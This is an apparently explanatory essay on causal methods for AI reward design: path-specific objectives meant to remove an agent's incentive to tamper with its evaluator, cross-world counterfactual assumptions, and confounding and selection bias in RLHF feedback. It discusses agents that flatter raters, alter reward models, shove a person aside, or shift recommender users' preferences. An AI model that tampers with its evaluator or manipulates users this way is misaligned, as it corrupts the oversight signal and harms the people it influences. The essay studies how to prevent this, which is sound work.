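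*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) divides the effect of a treatment among four paths, two of which pass through a recanting witness. Those two effects are generally not identifiable without stronger assumptions, but their sum is. In the example of the draft, trials can still show the total effect on reward, which is zero. Both path effects are zero in model I, whereas in model II a gain of 0.5 through the program cancels a loss of 0.5 through the reviewer.

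Designers could avoid the conflict by protecting the draft as well as the reviewer. Both S and Θ would then depend on W₀, and the average would be 0.5 in both models. But the agent would get no credit for a better draft, which may be most of what the designers want from it.

### Filling in the protected state anyway

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the delicate state.

With a policy baseline, the designers choose a trusted default policy, work out how the delicate state would evolve under it, and sample a value from the resulting distribution. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. With a state baseline, the designers specify how the delicate state tends to change by itself, without choosing a policy. The simplest option, a fixed state, keeps the delicate state at its initial value. This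 makes sense if the designers can record that value and expect it to change little.

These give quite different figures in the coin example. For the state baseline, suppose that under the designers' rule a reviewer is lax with probability 0.2.

| How the evaluator state is filled in | Average for A=1, model I | Average for A=1, model II |
|---|---|---|
| True counterfactual | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Policy baseline, fresh draw under A=0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
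| State baseline, lax with probability 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fixed state, reviewer initially strict | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of the three methods distinguishes the models. Fixing the state happens to give the right answer in model I, but it would have given 1.0 if the reviewer had been lax at the start. The policy baseline gives both actions an average of 0.75, but in model II the true averages are 1.0 for A=1 and 0.5 for A=0.

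Yet all three methods remove the incentive to tamper. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an instrumental control incentive for an agent that makes a single decision. Roughly, the agent has this incentive over a variable if its influence on that variable changes the utility it can expect under every optimal policy. The incentive requires a directed path in the causal diagram from the decision to the utility through the variable. If the designers fill in the delicate state with a value that depends on neither the action nor anything the action affects, there is no such path, so the agent has no such incentive, even if the value is a very poor estimate. If the filled-in value instead follows the actual dynamics of the environment, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning and the incentive returns.

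As in the one-step case, though, the ranking of the agent's actions still depends partly on a value that the designers chose.

Farquhar and colleagues do say that the objective is identifiable in a simulated environment, where designers can assume how outcomes in conflicting worlds are related. A simulator can run both actions with the same random numbers and read off W₀ and W₁ together. But it does this with functions that someone has chosen, and a simulator built on model I would match the real data just as well as one built on model II. (Decoupled approval, which gives feedback on an action other than the one taken, counts in their scheme as a policy baseline whose default policy is the agent's own.)

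### Barging and recommending

In the first of two simulations that tested the objective, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can get through only if it first pushes the person into the river. The person's position is the delicate state. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, so the short way earns it nothing and it goes the long way round.

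Farquhar and colleagues calculate an "oracle" score that subtracts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues also make the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, it takes the short way. Its average reward rises to 1.43 and its average oracle score falls to 0.9. The agent adapts to a change in the delicate state but doesn't try to cause one.

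This environment is a clean test of incentives but not of estimation, because nothing except the agent's barging moves the person. If the agent had gone the long way round, the person would still have been on the path.

The second simulation adapts a model of content recommendation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, meaning they visit more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. Twenty copies of the environment run for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps the training procedure replaces the worst recommenders with clones of the best. The path-specific objective changes the score used to rank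 them.

They tried all three ways of filling in the preferences. The fixed state was the users' initial preferences. For the policy baseline, they simulated how preferences would change if a recommender picked articles at random. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step. Over 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

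The three methods performed similarly, which is encouraging for designers who can't simulate their users well. But drift, accuracy and loyalty don't measure how close the filled-in preferences were to the counterfactual ones, so the similar results aren't evidence that any of the estimates was accurate.

### Influence without an incentive

Preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, and even when a random policy chose the articles, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender shows the same topics more often and so speeds up the drift without gaining from it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They say stability is hard to prove. In their example of an unstable case,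 a user's current views make radicalising content the most interesting content available, so a recommender that only tries to interest the user will radicalise them anyway.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions, which removes the incentive to change those opinions. But removing the incentive to influence one variable makes little practical difference if another variable acts as a proxy for it, since pursuing the proxy can lead to the same decisions. The click predictions must also leave out the effect of changed opinions, for example by training the model on data in which each user saw only one post.

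Designers who want to prevent all influence can penalise it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, compares path-specific objectives with impact measures, which subtract a penalty when the agent moves a variable away from a baseline. An impact measure also covers side effects, but it gives the agent a reason to control the variable to keep it near the baseline. If the penalty compares the two worlds episode by episode, the impact measure has the same identification problem. Carey suggests instead comparing the variable's overall distribution under the two policies, since experiments can measure that distribution. In the coin example, this penalty would be zero in both models, even though the action changes every draft and every reviewer in model II.

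## Which extra assumptions restore an answer, and can they be checked?

Experiments show how a system behaves under each action separately. To estimate the untouched reward from them, designers may have to add a cross-world assumption, which states how outcomes under conflicting conditions are related in the same case. Some involve different mechanisms, for example that the chance events affecting the task are independent of those affecting the evaluator. Others involve a single mechanism, for example how a draft would have turned out under another action if the chance events had been the same.

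Neither kind of assumption can replace the other. In the coin example, no two variables share any noise, yet the average untouched reward can be anything from 0.5 to 1. In the one-step example, suppose instead that we know how each mechanism responds: A=1 would get the task done whenever A=0 would, and the evaluator would be lax under A=1 whenever it would be lax under A=0. Unless we also assume that the two noises are independent, the average untouched reward can still be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.72, even if trials show no correlation between S and Θ under either action.

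### Independence between mechanisms

The one-step answer of 0.68 requires S₁ to be independent of Θ₀. Whether a causal diagram implies this depends on the type of causal model it represents. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) contrasts two types. In Pearl's model with independent errors, the noises of different variables are independent, so S₁ and Θ₀ are too. Robins's older model, usually called FFRCISTG, assumes independence only between variables within the same world. It can imply that S₁ is independent of Θ₁, but it doesn't determine whether S₁ is independent of Θ₀.

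*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives an example of a realistic process that satisfies Robins's model but violates Pearl's, which some people have argued cannot exist. The example uses two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In a trial (A=1), doctors assign the drug at random, and a clinic offers immune suppressants to patients whose eyes react badly. Outside the trial (A=0), people choose whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. Some people are more inclined than others to accept treatment. Outside the trial, this inclination affects eyesight only through who takes the drug. In the trial, it has no effect on who gets the drug, but it affects eyesight through who accepts the immune suppressants.

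So there is no confounding between drug and eyesight in either study. But the inclination links the drug a person would have taken outside the trial to the eyesight they would have had in it, which violates cross-world independence. An analyst with records of only A, the drug and eyesight would not detect this violation, even after randomizing both A and the drug.

The "overlap" and "no-overlap" models for the one-step example have the same structure, so they are less contrived than they look. Suppose some raters accept whatever a program offers them. Under A=0, the interface offers a one-click approval button, and these raters use it for everything. Under A=1, the agent instead offers to ask clarifying questions, which help it finish the task if the rater agrees. The rater's strictness then depends on how tired they are. The rater's agreeableness affects both Θ₀ and S₁, but within any one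 episode it affects only the evaluator (under A=0) or only the task (under A=1).

Robins and colleagues accept that finding no confounding in an experiment on both variables should make an investigator more confident of cross-world independence. A direct test would need to put the same person through both conditions, which is rarely possible. To get around this, they propose splitting the treatment into parts that an experimenter can set separately. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, object that independent errors involve a huge number of untestable assumptions that most purposes don't need. These assumptions also let analysts identify quantities, such as the figure of 0.68, that no randomized experiment on the recorded variables could identify.

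### One mechanism under two actions

In the coin example, half of all drafts are polished (W=1) under either action, and the untouched reward is 1 if W₀=1 or W₁=1. The experiments don't measure how often W₀ and W₁ agree.

| Assumption about the draft | W₀ and W₁ | Average untouched reward of A=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone response | always equal | 0.5 |
| Gumbel-max noise | always equal | 0.5 |
| Independent responses | equal half the time | 0.75 |
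| Flipping response | never equal | 1.0 |

All four assumptions fit the same experimental data.

Farquhar and colleagues need an assumption of this kind when they write that "counterfactual independence" would identify their objective over several steps and that designers can assume it in a simulator. Their formal model already includes independence between mechanisms, which is not enough. Independence between W₀ and W₁ would give an answer of 0.75 here, but simulators don't generally satisfy it. If a simulator uses the same random numbers for both actions, W₀ and W₁ will usually be strongly dependent. A simulator helps because its designers know the functions and can therefore calculate how W₀ and W₁ are related, whether or not they are independent.

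### Monotone responses

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) defines monotonicity for a binary action and a binary outcome. If A=1 produces the outcome at least as often as A=0, then there is no case in which A=0 would produce it and A=1 would not. In the coin example, the two actions produce the outcome equally often, so this applies in both directions and W₀ always equals W₁. This is a strong conclusion, because it means that an action with no average effect on the draft never affects any draft.

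Monotonicity also answers the single-episode question from the one-step example. As in the model with uniform noise, every evaluator that would be lax under A=0 would also be lax under A=1. The probability that an evaluator found lax under A=1 would also have been lax under A=0 is therefore again about 0.29. If Θ₀ and Θ₁ were independent, it would be 0.2.

For human raters, monotonicity means that if flattery makes raters more lenient on average, it makes no rater stricter. A rater who notices the flattery, becomes suspicious and grades more strictly would violate this. For an update to a reward model (a program trained to predict human ratings), monotonicity means that if the update makes the model approve more bad answers overall, it doesn't make the model reject any bad answer it used to approve. Retraining would probably violate this, but the developers can check by scoring the same answers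 with both versions.

### Invertible mechanisms

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies mechanisms that are invertible, or bijective, meaning that for fixed values of the direct causes, noise values and outcomes correspond one to one. Anyone who knows the mechanism, the causes and the outcome can then work out the noise exactly, change a cause, and compute what the outcome would have been. A model that adds noise to some function of the causes is a stricter special case.

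An example in De Lara (2025), *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, shows that invertibility alone doesn't determine the answer. In an imaginary trial, patients receive doses t between 0 and 10, and their health scores are normally distributed with mean 10 sin(πt/14) and variance 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, about 2.8 below the average for that dose. If the noise simply adds to the average, she would also have been 2.8 below average at a dose of 6, with a score of 6.9. If the noise changes sign above a dose of 5, she would have been 2.8 above average, with a score of 12.6. Both mechanisms are invertible and give the same distribution of health at every dose. In De Lara's third model, health at different doses is partly correlated, and Alice's predicted score at a dose of 6 is about 8.0 on average.

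Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that the counterfactuals of a single outcome are identifiable if the noise is independent of the direct causes and the outcome either strictly increases or strictly decreases with the noise. The direction must be the same for all values of the causes, because otherwise the mechanism with the sign change would qualify too. Every case then keeps its percentile when the causes change. For example, a rater who is stricter than 30% of raters after seeing a rough draft would also be stricter than 30% after seeing a polished one. Polish may make some raters stricter and others more lenient, but it can't change their order from most lenient to strictest. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) relaxes this to a condition called comonotonicity, which also applies to outcomes with only a few values and again gives 0.5 in the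 coin example.

Coin models I and II, in which the action leaves the draft alone and flips it, respectively, are both invertible, because the action and the draft together reveal how the coin landed. Requiring the draft to depend on the coin in the same direction under both actions excludes model II. The evaluator in the one-step example can't be invertible. If it is lax with probability 0.2 under A=0, invertibility would require its noise to be a coin with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. An invertible function of that coin could make the evaluator lax under A=1 only with probability 0.2 or 0.8, but the observed probability is 0.7.

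Reward-model updates pose a further problem because they usually change many parameters at once, and Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the monotonicity condition to outcomes with several dimensions.

### Gumbel-max noise

With more than two categories that have no natural order, "increasing" has no obvious meaning. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, four outcomes, such as a reviewer's possible verdicts, have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under one action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under another. One way to produce these is to lay the outcomes end to end between 0 and 1, each as long as its probability, and pick the one where a uniform random number lands. If we observe outcome 2 under the first action, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, the same number gives outcome 3 if the outcomes are laid out in numerical order but outcome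 4 if the mechanism puts 4 before 3, and no experiment reveals which order it uses.

A switch from 2 to 3 seems odd, because outcome 3 has become less likely while outcome 2 is as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such switches with a condition they call counterfactual stability. A case can switch outcomes only if the new outcome's probability has been multiplied by a larger factor than the old outcome's. Here, a case with outcome 2 can only keep that outcome or switch to 4.

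The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each outcome, it draws an independent Gumbel number, computed as −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. It adds this number to the logarithm of the outcome's probability and selects the outcome with the highest total. This procedure reproduces the original probabilities. To answer a counterfactual question, one samples Gumbel numbers consistent with what happened, substitutes the probabilities for the other action, and checks which outcome now has the highest total. In the example with four outcomes, a case that had outcome 2 keeps that outcome with probability 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and otherwise switches to outcome 4.

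In the coin example, both actions give probabilities of 0.5, so the totals don't change, W₀ equals W₁, and the average untouched reward is 0.5. This agrees with Oberst and Sontag's theorem that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when the action and outcome are binary. For a reviewer, the model means that the agent's action can change a verdict only to one that the action has made relatively more common. With more than two categories, Oberst and Sontag leave open whether other models also satisfy stability, so it isn't clear that stability alone settles the answer.

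Oberst and Sontag tried Gumbel-max counterfactuals on a simulator of sepsis treatment with four vital signs and three treatments, where the reward is 1 for discharge and −1 for death. They generated 1,000 patient histories of up to 20 steps with a good policy that took a random alternative action 5% of the time. They then hid blood glucose and diabetes from the data, estimated a model from the rest, and used it to learn a new policy. Two standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, but it did worse in fresh simulations. The counterfactuals overestimated the new policy's reward just as much on average, but they also identified the patients, about 10% of the total, who had died but would probably have lived under the new policy according to the model. In one of these cases, Oberst and Sontag found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose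 was dangerously low.

The experiment supports using the method to choose cases for human review, but it isn't evidence that the individual counterfactuals were accurate. A hidden trait of a human rater could distort an estimate of untouched reward, just as glucose distorted the estimates in this experiment.

### When models agree on every counterfactual

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, look for conditions under which two models give the same answer to every counterfactual question. Models with different noise give the same answers if one can relabel each variable's noise values one-to-one so that the noise probabilities match and the functions give the same results for all values of the causes. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) made a similar point about invertible mechanisms, including that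 the relabelling must not depend on the causes.

The two coin models fail this condition. Under A=0, the draft copies the coin in both models, so heads in one model must correspond to heads in the other. Under A=1, model II flips the draft, so heads in one model must correspond to tails in the other.

Chen and Du find sufficient conditions for invertible models and for "triangular monotonic" models, in which the variables have a fixed causal order and each one always increases or always decreases as its own noise increases. For a reward process, the triangular monotonic model extends the percentile assumption to the whole chain from draft to reviewer to reward.

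*Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) allows the direction to vary with context. For example, a sceptical reviewer might be unusually harsh on polished drafts and unusually gentle on rough ones. The paper still requires invertibility, and it also requires that the relabelling between any two models that fit the observations not depend on context. Together, these conditions identify every counterfactual.

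Data can't establish the added condition, though. For a continuous outcome, reversing any model's percentiles in some contexts gives a model that fits the observations equally well, but the relabelling now depends on context. The condition can therefore hold only if something other than data has already excluded such models. In the coin example, the designers would have to know whether A=1 reverses the direction, which is what they wanted to find out.

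Tan and colleagues tested their method, CausalInverter, on artificial data where they knew the true counterfactuals. The 108 configurations combined three kinds of mechanism, four kinds of noise, three numbers of variables (3, 5 and 10) and three sample sizes (2,000, 10,000 and 50,000). The table gives the mean squared error of the counterfactual predictions.

| True mechanism | Additive noise | Triangular monotonic | Invertible flow | CausalInverter |
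|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction everywhere | 0.0071 | 0.0017 | 0.0036 | 0.0000 |
| Direction flips at a threshold | 0.7288 | 0.7286 | 0.7297 | 0.1611 |
| Direction flips smoothly | 0.5934 | 0.5929 | 0.5941 | 0.0961 |

The three standard families do well when the direction is constant and badly when it isn't. CausalInverter recovered the direction about 97% of the time. Observations alone don't generally determine the direction, so this result presumably depends on built-in restrictions that suit the test mechanisms. In a simulated object-pushing task, where reversals are weaker, a simple linear model was right 75% of the time about whether the push would have succeeded, while CausalInverter was right only 56% of the time.

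### Replaying the noise in a simulator

A simulator can replay the same random numbers under both actions and so record W₀ and W₁ together, but the answer depends on how the programmer wrote the code. Suppose the program draws a uniform number u and, under both actions, makes the draft polished when u is below 0.5. Replaying the noise gives an average untouched reward of 0.5. If the code for A=1 instead makes the draft polished when u is 0.5 or more, the average is 1.0. If A=1 only makes the program draw one extra random number before it reaches the draft, the two drafts depend on different draws and the average is 0.75. All three programs produce the same statistics under each action. The result carries over to the real world only if the program's functions match the real mechanisms and its random numbers play the same role as the real circumstances behind them.

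*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) argues that models should include only noise variables that correspond to something real, and that sometimes no such variable determines the outcome. If a model includes every real cause and the outcome is still partly random, Beckers assumes that the outcomes under different actions are independent. In the coin example, this assumption gives 0.75 if pure chance decides whether the draft is polished.

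Showing that a model includes every cause may be very hard, but Beckers points to systems that people have built, including computer programs and AI systems. Developers who have saved a reward model's training code, data order and random seed can rerun an update on different feedback with everything else unchanged, so the update itself is a known mechanism. They would still need to know what feedback people would have given under A=0.

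### Dawid's objection and the replies

Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objects that nobody can observe a counterfactual or test the assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid considers counterfactuals unnecessary for questions about the effects of actions and prefers Bayesian decision analysis, which compares the predicted consequences of each available choice. He also endorses what he calls Jeffreys's Law, the principle that models no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inferences. The coin models violate this principle because no experiment can distinguish them, yet they give different untouched rewards, 0.5 and 1.0. Someone who accepts the objection could still score an agent with a fresh draw of the evaluator state, but would have to treat the score as the product of a rule the designers chose,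 not as an estimate of what would have happened.

Dawid and Senn (2023) raise the objection again in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, this time against proposals by Pearl and others to choose medical treatments partly by what would have happened under the treatment not given. They call this approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to cause harm.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies that many counterfactual assumptions have testable consequences, and that comparing experimental with non-experimental data can refute monotonicity. In the coin example, monotonicity implies that the action never changes the draft, so half of all drafts should be polished even when the agent chooses its own actions. Suppose the agent can sometimes predict how a draft will turn out and chooses accordingly. If 70% of the drafts in its logs are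 polished, monotonicity is false. The average untouched reward must also be at least 0.7, because every polished draft in the logs is a case where W₀=1 or W₁=1. If the agent can't predict how drafts will turn out, half of the logged drafts will be polished whether or not monotonicity holds.

Such a test can refute an assumption but can't confirm it. *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution* (2026) derives tests for assumptions that exclude certain combinations of outcomes, such as "A=1 never turns a polished draft into a rough one". Passing shows only that some joint distribution is consistent with both the assumption and the data. In the coin example, the assumption about drafts passes because polished drafts are equally common under both actions, but in model II it is false for half of all drafts. The percentile assumption can't be confirmed either.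 *Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Design Using Comonotonicity* (2025) notes that even an ideal randomized trial can't verify that people keep their rank from one treatment to another.

Pearl also suggests testing counterfactuals by repetition. The probability that a headache would have persisted without aspirin can be read as a prediction about whether aspirin will help the same person next time, which researchers can test by following people over many headaches. The test requires the person's relevant characteristics to stay the same. It could work when the reward depends on a rater's stable temperament, but not when it depends on one-off luck in writing a draft. It is also unreliable when the agent's action has a lasting effect on the rater, as reward tampering may.

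Pearl argues more broadly that relying on untestable assumptions is harmless if a conclusion has no practical consequences, and that if it does have consequences, those make the assumptions testable. The coin example seems to be a counterexample. Suppose the designers compare A=1 with another action whose untouched reward they know to be 0.7. They would reject A=1 under model I and choose it under model II, so the assumption affects what they do. But if they choose A=1, half of the programs will work and the observed reward will average 0.5 under either model, so the designers couldn't tell from the results which model was right.

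De Lara accepts that many counterfactual assumptions are arbitrary and can't be tested, but still wants analysts to be able to use them, because concepts such as individual fairness depend on them. His method separates the part of a model that experiments can test from the counterfactual part, which the analyst chooses rather than estimates. In the coin example, designers could report the trial results along with q, the fraction of drafts they believe A=1 flips. Anyone who disagrees about q could then recalculate the average untouched reward, 0.5 + 0.5q, using their own value.

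## How do hidden causes of human feedback distort the estimate?

Human raters differ in expertise, patience and mood, and developers seldom record these traits. A hidden trait can distort an estimate of the untouched reward in two ways. First, it may affect both which answer a rater gets and how they rate it, so that one kind of answer goes mostly to strict raters. Developers can prevent this by choosing the answer at random. Second, it may affect both how well the task turns out and how the rater judges the result, for example because experts write clearer requests and are also harder to please. Choosing the answer at random doesn't prevent this, so the average untouched reward still can't be identified from the data.

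### A trait that affects which answer people get

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, half of them experts. Experts receive long answers 80% of the time and approve 50% of the answers they receive. The other users receive long answers 20% of the time and approve 90%. An answer's length does not affect whether a user approves it.

| Users | Long answers approved | Short answers approved |
|---|---|---|
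| 500 experts | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| 500 others | 90 of 100 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Everyone | 290 of 500 (58%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |

Long answers look 24 points worse than short ones. If a reward model were trained on these logs without the expertise column, training the chatbot on it would make answers shorter, although no user cares about length. If the chatbot chose the length at random, approval would be 70% for both lengths.

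The same bias arises in the running example if the designers rely on logs in which the agent chose its own actions. (The agent's inclination can be informative too. Bareinboim and colleagues describe policies that take the agent's intended action into account, which is useful in bandit problems with unobserved confounders.)

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, added a confounder to data from Academia Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers to questions. Answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani put "Happy Monday!" at the start of every Monday answer, so that the day of the week affected both the text and the score, and then trained a small language model to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers to the same question.

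The bias in the training pairs was slight. In pairs with exactly one answer from a Monday, the Monday answer won 958 times and lost 887 times. Yet the word "Happy" appeared in 21.2% of the model's answers after preference training, up from 13.7% after it had only learned to imitate the site's answers. The experiment did not include a comparison with a phrase attached to randomly chosen answers, so preference training itself may explain part of the increase.

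Loghmani also compared logged data with experimental data, using headline tests from the news site Upworthy. Some models learned from pairs of headlines that had competed in the same test. Others learned from the click rate of a single headline per test, which is roughly the data a company would have if it ran no experiments. At ranking headlines in new tests, the largest model scored 0.82 when trained on pairs and 0.74 when trained on single headlines, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confounding doesn't account for the whole gap, because the models trained on single headlines also had about a quarter as many headlines to learn from.

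Developers usually tune a model by checking its predictions on data they set aside. When those data are also logged, the check can favour a model that has learned the confounder. When Loghmani used logged click rates this way, the check favoured a model that ranked headlines less well in the randomized tests. The model that did best in those tests had a penalty on large weights almost three times as strong, and it tracked monthly swings in click rates less closely.

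### A trait that affects both the task and the evaluator

Now suppose the experimenter randomizes A, so that users' traits no longer affect which action the agent takes. Half the users are experts. They explain what they want, so the candidate action succeeds for them with probability 0.8, and under A=0 they pass everything with probability only 0.1. For the others, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. The overall figures are still 0.6 and 0.2, as in the running example. If S₁ and Θ₀ are independent within each group, the probability that both equal 1 is

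0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.10,

and the average untouched reward is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.10 = 0.70.

If the hidden trait is mood instead, the correction is in the opposite direction. Users in a good mood answer the agent's questions, so the candidate action succeeds with probability 0.8, and they pass everything with probability 0.3. For users in a bad mood, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. The overall figures are unchanged, but S₁ and Θ₀ now both equal 1 with probability 0.14, and the average untouched reward is 0.66.

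A designer who ignores the trait will calculate 0.68 in both cases. These examples are mild, and other hidden traits could put the answer anywhere in the earlier range of 0.6 to 0.8. The designer might notice a hidden trait from a correlation between S and Θ in the A=0 episodes, but expertise would probably make that correlation negative and mood would make it positive, so the two effects could cancel if both traits are present.

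### Raters who change during the work

Mood and fatigue also vary within one person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens if raters who work under sustained strain come to prefer different answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a language model on human ratings.) They write the probability that a rater in state s prefers answer y to answer y′ as

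p_s = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s)).

Here x is the prompt, r is the answer's score for a rater in that state, and σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The reward model learns from the average of p_s over the states the raters were in.

For example, suppose 40% of rested raters and 70% of strained raters prefer a soothing answer to a blunt one. If two-thirds of the labels come from strained raters, the soothing answer wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model will rank it higher, although most rested raters would choose the blunt answer. If raters' moods vary independently around a stable preference, their effects mostly average out over many labels, but a persistent shift like this one does not. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the shift, because people who work under the same conditions may all shift the same way.

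This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but have no results yet, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers.

Randomizing which answers each rater sees would not fix the problem, because it would give an accurate average over the wrong mix of rater states. Whether the untouched reward includes the bias depends on its cause. If long working hours tire the raters, they would be equally tired under the safe policy, so the untouched reward includes the bias. If the agent's outputs tire them, their state is part of Θ, and the calculation should use the state they would have been in under A=0.

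### Adjusting for recorded traits

When developers have recorded the trait C, they can calculate approval separately for each group and weight the groups by their share of all users:

E[R | do(A=a)] = Σ_c P(C=c) × E[R | A=a, C=c].

When expertise is recorded, this gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% for both long and short answers. Recording expertise also helps when a trait links the task to the evaluator. Using expertise as C in the earlier one-step formula recovers the 0.70, provided that S₁ and Θ₀ are independent within each expertise group.

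Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat reward modelling as a causal problem and contrast the assumptions it needs with common ways of collecting data. Causal inference usually starts from three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded rating is the one this person would give if someone assigned them this answer.
- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same recorded traits, who gets which answer is unrelated to how they would rate it.
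- Overlap: people with any given traits have some chance of getting each kind of answer.

If every expert had received a long answer and everyone else a short one, the data would contain none of the expert ratings of short answers that the formula needs. Overlap is especially hard to get with text, because almost every prompt and answer is unique. At best, the data will overlap in the features that determine the rating, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. If the truthful answers in a dataset are nearly always the helpful ones, a reward model can't learn from it which quality people were rewarding.

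Kobalczyk and van der Schaar single out confounding by user-specific factors, such as the user's objective. The same person often writes the prompt and judges the answers, so their objective affects both. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset they use in an experiment, people who judged helpfulness mostly asked for ordinary assistance, while people who judged harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. A reward model can learn to associate each standard of judgment with a type of prompt, and it may then apply the wrong standard when somebody who cares about harmlessness asks an ordinary question.

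They show that naive reward models fail in this way and that causally informed designs can make them more robust. They also argue for targeted interventions in how developers collect data, because a better model can't remove some limits of observational data. An obvious intervention would be to have people judge prompts that someone else wrote, by a standard assigned at random.

It also matters which rater traits developers adjust for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes models that give each rater a single reliability score. One score can't describe a rater who is dependable about code and careless about poetry, so newer models use recorded characteristics of the rater. Developers should also record traits before the rater sees the answer. If they ask about mood afterwards, the response partly reflects the answer's effect on the rater, and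 adjusting for it would remove some of the effect they want to estimate.

### People who never leave a rating

Most users of a chatbot don't rate its answers, and those who do aren't representative. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied users and 40% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company receives 40 positive ratings and 80 negative ones, for an approval rate of 33% instead of 80%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system with a similar gap, with 34% approval in the raw feedback and an estimated 83% after correction.

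The standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, counts each rating as many times as needed to stand in for similar users who stayed silent:

estimated average = (1/N) Σ T_i Y_i / e(X_i).

T_i is 1 if user i left a rating and 0 otherwise, Y_i is the rating, N is the number of users, and e(X_i) is the probability that someone with the same recorded features X_i leaves one. The formula works if e is correct and above zero for everyone, and if users with the same features are equally likely to rate whether or not they are satisfied. The last condition fails in the example. Weighting the positive ratings by 1/0.05 and the negative ones by 1/0.4 would give the right answer, 80%, but the company can't learn the probabilities 0.05 and 0.4 from the ratings because it doesn't know how many silent users were satisfied. It would have to survey a random sample of users to learn them.

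"Doubly robust" estimators add a model that predicts the missing ratings, and they give the right answer in large samples if either that model or the propensities are correct. *PUID* (2026) points out that, in recommender systems, both weighting and doubly robust methods fail if an unrecorded factor, such as a user's intent or finances, affects both what the user sees and how they rate it. One response is to assume a limit on the hidden factor's strength and calculate bounds.

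Reward models trained on logged behaviour have the same difficulty. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues) reweights logged feedback by the probability that a user gives any. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies an even less informative signal, whether the user copies the answer. A copy means that the user liked the answer and tends to copy things in that kind of conversation. A user who doesn't copy the answer may have disliked it or had no use for a copy. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to predict liking and another to predict the tendency to act, and uses both to estimate the probability that a user liked an answer they didn't copy.

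They tested it on three public datasets of rated answers, after hiding ratings to imitate users who don't give feedback. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
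| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

In this test, the two standard corrections do little better than no correction, and sometimes do worse. They were designed for explicit ratings, and here they still treat uncopied answers as disliked.

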